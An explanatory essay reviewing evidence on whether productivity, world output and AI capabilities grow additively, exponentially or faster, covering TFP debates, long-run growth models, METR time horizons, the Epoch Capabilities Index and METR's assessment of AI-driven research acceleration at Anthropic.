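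Nearly all of that advantage came from volatility. The percentage swings in TFP have become smaller since 1954. An additive model with constant noise predicts this, because a swing of the same absolute size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. When both models allow the noise to shrink over time, the ratio falls from 50 to 1.56. A ratio of 1.56 raises a 10% prior probability on the additive model to only 15%.

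Philippon treats the decline in the volatility of growth as evidence that growth is additive. The standard deviation of yearly percentage changes fell from 4.9% before the war to 1.5% after it, while that of absolute changes fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. But the economy could have become steadier for other reasons, and the choice of baseline depends on the trend rather than the variation around it.

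The post's other complaint is that lines with breaks can fit almost anything. Philippon's four straight pieces since 1600 need eleven numbers (three dates, four slopes and four levels of noise), while a plain exponential needs two. When the author gave the exponential the same number of breaks, starting from the dates Philippon chose for his lines, the British data favoured the exponential by a factor of 3,742. The author warns that a number this large more likely reflects a mistake in fitting the models, but the result doesn't support straight lines.

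Jones and colleagues answer much of this criticism for the United States since 1890. Their main models have two parameters each. In one variation, they gave both the additive and exponential models two breaks and estimated the dates from the data, and the additive model still ended with a probability near 1. The result was the same when they gave the additive model only one break and the exponential model two. These results bear most directly on the stagnation thesis, because an exponential model with two breaks can have a fast period followed by a slow one. The exponential model's growth rate stepped up around the 1940s and down around the 1960s, but its forecasts were still worse than the additive model's.

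When each model allowed the amount of noise to change three times, to account for volatility, the additive model again performed better. Its average squared error was also 57% lower in a comparison of single best forecasts, which ignores each model's estimate of the uncertainty.

The LessWrong post may still be right about the data it used. It scored one-year changes, and over one year the two curves are almost identical. Ten-year forecasts test the trend better, though the data contain far fewer non-overlapping ten-year periods.

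Nobody has answered the objection about the British data. Jones and colleagues tested equal numbers of breaks only on American data, so the case for straight lines is good for the United States since the 1930s and weak for earlier centuries. They acknowledge they can't rule out curves that bend upwards less than an exponential. A comment under the LessWrong post gives an example, citing work by the economist Robert Lucas which implies that growth in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan was roughly proportional to time to the power of 1.5.

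### Whether TFP measures technology

Technology might not grow additively even if TFP does. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen asks whether TFP is real or just a leftover that depends on an arbitrary line between innovation and investment. If a company buys a much better machine and statisticians count the improvement as extra capital, the innovation doesn't appear in TFP. TFP growth could then slow because more innovation is built into equipment.

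Philippon's partial answer is that the additive model also predicted the path of output per hour well from 1984 to 2019. Statisticians can measure output per hour without separating capital from technology, so errors in measuring capital are less likely to have created the straight line. This doesn't show that output per hour depends only on technology. Fort and colleagues, for example, found that firms' growth slowed for reasons other than a shortage of patented ideas.

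The shape of the curve also depends on how economists define TFP. Some definitions include the effect of a better-educated workforce, and others remove it. Economists can also treat technology as multiplying labour and capital together, or as multiplying labour alone. Philippon tried all four combinations on US data for 1947–2019:

| Technology multiplies | Education | Average gain per year (1947 = 1) | Change in the yearly gain, 1947–2019 |
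|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital | included | 0.028 | almost none |
| Labour and capital | removed | 0.021 | down about 40% |
| Labour only | included | 0.057 | up about 60% |
| Labour only | removed | 0.041 | almost none |

The two large changes are not statistically significant, so any one of the four measures could follow a straight line, but they can't all do so. With capital's share at 30%, technology that multiplies labour alone equals ordinary TFP to the power of 1/0.7, so if one is a straight line, the other is a curve. Exponential growth avoids this problem because an exponential raised to any power is still an exponential. However, constant exponential growth fits the data less well. With education removed, the growth rate fell from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010, a statistically significant decline.

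The main results use a measure that includes education, and Americans may not be able to repeat the twentieth century's large rise in schooling. Philippon also cites research that attributes 20% to 40% of the growth in output per hour over about sixty years to the better use of talent, as women and Black men entered professions that had been largely closed to them. That change can happen only once, and if these sources of growth run out and nothing replaces them, productivity will fall below even the straight line.

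## World output since prehistory

Total factor productivity has probably grown more slowly than exponentially since the 1930s, but over the last thousand years incomes have grown faster than exponentially. Romer shows this with a short calculation in *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for a thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on $0.0001 a year, far too little to survive. If the growth rate had been falling all that time, as it does under additive growth, they would have had even less.

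So growth must have sped up, but the calculation doesn't show whether this happened once, a few times or continuously, and a forecaster needs to know which. Romer estimates that income per person in Western Europe and the United States has risen about 64-fold since the year 1000. At 2% a year, a 64-fold rise takes only 210 years, so incomes could have stood still until about 1790 and grown exponentially ever since.

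### Growth rates and the evidence for them

Economists who study very long periods usually look at gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, and better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. Income per person therefore hides most of the early progress. These figures, in 1990 dollars, are based on Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*:

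| Year | World output | Growth per year since the previous row | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 billion | – | – |
| 1820 | $741 billion | 0.05% | 1,300 years |
| 2000 | about $37 trillion | 2.2% | 32 years |
| 2019 | $74 trillion | 3.7% | 19 years |

Davidson (2021) uses the same data in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to date the acceleration more closely. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500.

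The early figures are mostly guesses. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known series on long-run growth, writes in *The World Economy* (2003) that the most comprehensive evidence before 1820 is for population. But for most countries before 1500, he took his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

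Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones got their numbers. They estimated Burma's population back to 400 BCE, although their only evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred a low figure for world population in the year 1 because it fit an exponential curve better. Any steady growth in their data for the first millennium is therefore partly a result of their assumptions.

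### Hanson's exponential eras

Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he combines three terms that each grow at a constant rate. The faster terms start out tiny, so each makes little difference for a long time and then comes to dominate. His preferred version gives these eras:

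| Era | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because it seems to put the start of the industrial era two centuries after the steam engine. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly because the two competed for land, but that the transition to industry was slow because industry and farming helped each other. On this account, the world economy's growth rate is still rising towards 11% a year.

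Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best curve that accelerates continuously. But Hanson's curve has eight adjustable parameters, while the simplest accelerating curves have only two or three, so we should expect it to fit better.

The curve's forecasts have been poor so far. It implies that world output should have grown by about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, but output grew by 3.7%. Hanson also estimated when a fourth era might begin, in which the economy would double every week or two. If output doubles about as many times in the industrial era as it did in one of the earlier two, the fourth era should have started in 1976 or 1996, depending on which era is used. Hanson suggested that it could still begin within a century, but two past transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third.

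### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead looked for one rule that would cover the whole period since 10,000 BCE. If *y* is world output, the rule is

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*,

plus random shocks and a small correction for depreciation. When *B* is zero, growth is exponential. When *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is the reinvestment model again, except that the return rises by 46% each time the economy doubles.

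Each doubling then takes about two-thirds as long as the last. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, so without shocks the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and then 6. Infinitely many of these periods fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite.

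Infinite output is impossible, so the rule must fail at some point, but Roodman argues that it may be accurate until then. The equations assume that every discovery spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take years to adopt. With such delays, output could become enormous but not infinite. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than a couple of centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or shrink.

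The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820 many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The smooth version of the curve that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of over 6% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, but the world economy has been growing by about 3%.

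Forecasters have also had to keep moving the date when their curves reach infinity. The accelerating curve that Hanson rejected, fitted to data up to about 2000, reached infinity in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates growth between about 0 and 500 CE to a date between 1700 and 2000, and growth between 500 and 1000 CE to around 2100.

### Continuous acceleration or a single jump

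*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that growth may have jumped only once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this increase continued an older trend. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer had supported continuous acceleration with population figures going back a million years. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological data, which economists had mostly ignored, fitted continuous acceleration no better.

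Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. A 50% error in the estimate of world population in the year 1 would be enough to explain the apparent speed-up after that date. But he pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that it did so too gradually to fit a model with a few exponential eras. He also preferred a model of continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions.

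In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes. But Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer found, and output reaches infinity with any *B* above zero. Roodman also noted that Hanson's eras lead to a similar outcome. If growth in each era is over a hundred times faster than in the last, the era after next could begin within days of the next one, with output doubling every few seconds.

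For forecasting, whether growth will speed up again matters more than the difference between Hanson and Roodman. The data before 1500 can't settle that question. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. Forecasters therefore have to rely more on explanations of why growth sped up.

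### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which people think of better ways to grow food, more food supports more people, and more people think of more ideas. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The date was a joke, but the curve matched earlier population estimates well.

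Roodman illustrates how such a loop speeds up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

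This example assumes that each unit of technology takes the same effort to develop. But growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of people looking for them rises fast enough. For most of history, better technology increased that number automatically.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) describes how the loop broke. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. By then, people in richer countries were having fewer children than they could afford to feed. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Even without smaller families, the loop could not have kept speeding up forever, because people can only have children so quickly. Tractors and other machines replaced some of the missing workers, but Alexander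 points out that tractors can't invent things.

Davidson dates the break to about 1880. The two dates are compatible because birth rates fell first in the countries with the most advanced technology, while poorer countries kept adding to world population and later began to catch up. World output could therefore keep accelerating for decades after growth in the leading countries had become steady.

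Alexander also suggests, following Christiano, that total output stayed on its old accelerating path through the Industrial Revolution but began to outrun population growth, so people became richer instead of more numerous. Roodman's tests count against this, since output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above what the earlier trend predicted.

Population can't fully explain what happened next either. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown at a fairly steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The likely reason is that a rising share of Americans went into research, which made up for slower population growth. If so, steady growth depended on two large changes roughly cancelling out. Roodman argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain than constant growth, because most models produce constant growth only when economists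 assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate.

The evidence for the loop in earlier periods is also weaker than its simplicity suggests. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer predict continuous acceleration if one of its main parameters is estimated from newer data. He also thinks the model exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation.

### Crawford's flywheel

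Crawford's 2025 chapter "The Flywheel", published on Roots of Progress, adds several feedback loops. A richer economy can spend more on research. Better science produces better instruments, which help scientists learn more. Larger markets make it worthwhile to build better transport and communications, which make markets larger still. Growth also encourages people to create institutions such as corporations, research universities and venture capital, which then support more growth.

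Crawford's main example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but inventors had working machines only in the late 1700s, and farmers didn't use them widely until the mid-1800s. Water mills already did other heavy work, so the idea wasn't difficult. Inventors lacked precise metal parts, investors, newspapers to advertise in and railways to deliver the machines. He argues that a delay like this would now last only a few years.

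In the chapter, he treats the constant return in his 2021 essay as a good approximation only over the short run, because growth also improves the ways people produce more growth. His long-run baseline is now acceleration, and he writes that "unprecedented growth rates may turn out to be the entirely precedented future."

Crawford makes a good case that these loops exist, but he doesn't estimate how strong they are. Growth accelerates only if the loops more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Since 1970, research spending, computing power and world trade have expanded enormously, yet growth in the leading countries has slowed. Some of the gains that helped the threshing machine are also hard to repeat, such as the large gains from a country's first postal service or railway network.

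Crawford contrasts the accelerating world economy with the United Kingdom, whose GDP he says grew steadily by "about 4%/year" over 200 years. The real rate was about half that. Romer's method shows why 4% can't be right, since an economy growing at that rate expands about 2,550-fold in two centuries. British GDP is now roughly £3 trillion, so 200 years ago it would have been £1.2 billion, or about £60 a year in today's money for each of some 20 million people. At 2% a year, the figure is a more believable £2,900 per person. Historical estimates put growth at 2.2% a year from 1831 to 1872 and 2.0% from 1873 to 1896. The mistake doesn't undermine Crawford's point that British growth was roughly exponential, but it greatly overstates normal growth in a leading economy.

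### Steady growth since 1900

These long-run trends suggest different baselines. World output accelerated for centuries and perhaps millennia. But in the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Chad Jones, and growth has been slower since 1970.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. World output includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, while US income per person includes neither. The rest depends on whether the slowdown is a "blip" that future historians will barely notice or the start of a lasting reversal, a question The Roots of Progress leaves open. Davidson would give some weight to both trends, relying more on the steady trend for the near future, because the data are better, and more on the accelerating trend for longer forecasts.

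But a longer forecast should also depend on whether the cause of the old trend still operates. If population growth caused most of the acceleration, the thousands of years before 1900 are a poor guide to the next century unless something else, such as AI, can increase the number of researchers as the economy grows. If Crawford's other feedback loops caused much of it, growth could speed up again even with a shrinking population, but then it is harder to explain why growth has slowed since 1970 while most of those loops were still operating.

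## Artificial intelligence

AI might restart the old loop between people and ideas if it can do the work of researchers. Whether AI's own progress has been additive, exponential or faster depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Researchers measure AI in hours of human work, points on an index and percentages of questions answered correctly, and steady progress on one scale can look like acceleration or a slowdown on another.

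### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, not how long the model runs. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

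METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, which has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

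where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The same curve gives a stricter 80% horizon of *h* ÷ 4^(1/*k*), which is a quarter of *h* when *k* is 1.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

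AI time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth rate has risen. The first three figures below come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review story.

| Period | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
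|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Figure reported in November 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold |

Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, but the original trend was closer to seven months, so the four-month figure must apply to more recent models.

### Exponential or faster

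METR fitted several curves to data on AI models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola like Roodman's, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown.

A single exponential can't explain why the doubling time has shortened since then. Growth may be accelerating continuously, or its rate may have risen once, when developers began to train models to reason through problems by trial and error. This training, called reinforcement learning, works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test. Two or three years of faster growth are too few to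 distinguish a single increase from continuous acceleration. The two are also hard to distinguish in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

A doubling of the time horizon may represent more progress at some lengths than at others. In METR's method, every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and their horizons then doubled faster.

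### The limits of the test set

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly a forecast based on the trend went wrong. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

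The estimated horizon had doubled in two months, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean that the horizon had barely grown since Opus 4.5, and the high end that it had doubled about every three weeks. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had just increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

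How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain, especially for the longest tasks, where METR often relies on an expert's guess. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Errors like these matter less for the growth rate. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown even faster than the chart shows.

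METR published a new version in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can score, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, although models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

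### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark test can track AI progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises along an S-curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. It estimates capability and difficulty together from all the scores, so a model that has nearly perfect scores on easy benchmarks can still gain points on harder ones.

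Progress on the index has been uneven. Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model from Anthropic, brought more than eight months of progress in two months, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

If the best score rose by a steady 10 points a year, the graph would be a straight line, but that wouldn't make AI progress additive. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius, so a score of 110 isn't 10% better than one of 100 in any meaningful sense. To turn points into percentages, we need an outside unit such as hours of human work. If horizons double every seven months, a steady 10 points a year corresponds to exponential growth in hours, by a factor of 3.3 each year. If they double every four months, the factor is 8.

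*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of capability. Without equal units, words like "exponential" and "plateau" describe the scale as much as AI. The objection is right about capability in general, but it has less force against measures that people care about directly, such as the cost of finishing a particular job.

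Percentage scores have a further problem, because they must flatten near 100%. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose that the best model solves 5% of the problems on a new test, and that the odds of solving a problem then grow exponentially, fivefold every three months. The score follows this path:

| Months after release | Score | Gain since the previous row |
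|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 21% | 16 points |
| 6 | 57% | 36 points |
| 9 | 87% | 30 points |
| 12 | 97% | 10 points |

Someone who looked only at the scores would see progress speed up and then slow sharply, when nothing about the underlying trend had changed.

Saturation affects the index too. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of how Anthropic uses the method, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Only a few difficult tests could distinguish it from competing models, so its score depended heavily on which ones were included. The index is therefore least reliable for the newest models, whose scores are needed to tell whether progress has sped up.

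### Computation, money and staff

Chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year, fast enough to grow 18-fold in about two years. The cost of a training run was growing more slowly, about 2.4-fold a year, because chips were getting cheaper. OpenAI's staff also grew quickly, from about 770 in November 2023 to more than 1,700 by the following September, according to the New York Times, though many of them didn't do research.

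Computation could account for the original trend in time horizons. If it grew 4.5-fold a year while horizons grew 3.3-fold, each doubling of computation came with about 0.8 of a doubling in the horizon. The same relationship can't easily explain the faster growth since, because computation would have had to grow about 13-fold a year for horizons to grow 8-fold. Developers probably made up some of the difference by moving computation into reinforcement learning. They can do this only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

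Better methods also helped. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling almost threefold a year. More computation therefore explains only part of the trend. But finding better methods takes researchers and experiments, and companies were rapidly adding both.

As with chips, exponential progress in AI has required exponentially growing inputs. These inputs cannot keep growing this fast for long. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $80 billion in five years and over $6 trillion in ten.

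AI companies have so far been able to pay because their revenue has grown even faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of the leading companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth could look super-exponential like this even if each company grew at a constant rate. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with 90 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of it. The total can't grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the companies starts growing faster.

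### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

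Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

| Measurement | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

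METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The arbitrary scale of the index matters less here. The pace rose from 10 to 19 points a year, and this 1.9-fold increase would be the same with any zero point and unit Epoch AI might have chosen, just as a room that warms twice as fast in Celsius also warms twice as fast in Fahrenheit. The comparison fails if points near the top of the scale represent less improvement than points lower down, which is hard to check because so many benchmarks are close to saturation.

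METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's assessment. AI's role seems to have grown during the year. In the spring, Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025.

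Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check on how it divides computation between safety and capabilities. METR had an incentive to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since criticism could endanger its future access, but it openly criticized the redactions. METR also disagreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

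If METR is right, progress measured in hours of human work has been faster than exponential for at least the past year. But this could be a one-time increase in pace. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR also found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

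### Performance on real work

Most of these results come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but real jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a time horizon derived from the Epoch index with what AI agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google. On 1 September, the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for both measures, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33.

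OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the source of the company's figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without human help. The last two rows below are rough calculations that apply METR's formula to the first two:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
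| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam is therefore right that reliability on real work has grown much more slowly than the forecasts assumed, but the same data show rapid exponential progress in what agents can sometimes do. The calculation relies on only two success rates for each month, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them.

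An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because agents lack access to some system. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, the 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable the model was. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

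## What each baseline implies for forecasts of transformative technology

Suppose a quantity stands at 1, is currently growing by 0.1 a year, and something important happens when it reaches 100. Reaching 100 takes 990 years if growth is additive, about 46 years if it is exponential, and 9.9 years if the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity.

All three paths follow the same rule,

yearly gain = 0.1 × level^*p*,

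with *p* equal to 0, 1 and 2. For any *p* other than 1, the quantity reaches a threshold *X* after

(*X*^(1−*p*) − 1) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − *p*)) years.

| *p* | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (additive) | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 58 | 100 |
| 1 (exponential) | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 37 | 50 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 |

Nobody knows exactly how capable AI must be to transform the economy. A forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too low, at 100 instead of 1,000, will be wrong by 9,000 years on the additive path, 23 years on the exponential path and about a month when *p* is 2. When *p* is 2, the current growth rate matters far more than the threshold. If the quantity starts out growing by 0.05 a year instead of 0.1, it takes twice as long to reach 100.

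The choice of curve matters much less for quantities that grow slowly. If US TFP starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, then after 50 years it reaches 1.5 on the additive path and about 1.64 on the exponential one. Even with *p* at 2, TFP only reaches 2. None of these paths leads to another Industrial Revolution within fifty years, so anyone who forecasts one that soon must expect a break in the trend.

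### AI and the broken feedback loop

Davidson treats such a break, into faster-than-exponential growth, as the default once AI systems can replace people in both production and research. A richer economy could build more of these systems, which would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke. This argument is not a forecast of when such systems will arrive.

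Davidson also draws on models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century. In these models, doubling capital raises output by only 26% if capital earns a third of income. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and any improvement in technology raises it further.

Growth might accelerate even if AI doesn't replace everyone. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2023 paper in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu combined this model with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. On that estimate, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%. Growth then accelerates if doubling everything else an economy can accumulate raises output by more than 60%, because the two gains together more than double output (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). In their model, this requires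 capital, including AI workers, to receive more than 68% of income, about twice its current share.

Hammond doubts that the 25% would hold. Bloom and colleagues estimated it from past data, and an economy with a practically unlimited supply of AI researchers would be far outside the range of that data. Like the reinvestment model, models of this kind are very sensitive to small changes in returns.

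Economists mostly expect the recent exponential trend to continue. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the respondents saw growth rates only for 1900–2000, and the survey didn't mention AI or ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their answers show that economists extend the recent trend by default, but are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do research. Davidson concludes only that explosive growth is plausible by 2100, and considers stagnation highly plausible too.

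Karnofsky argues in *This can't go on* that even today's growth is too fast to last. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people couldn't leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky therefore expects growth to slow, accelerate until it reaches its limits, or end in collapse. Some readers objected that people might keep making life better without using more material, and Karnofsky responds in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*.

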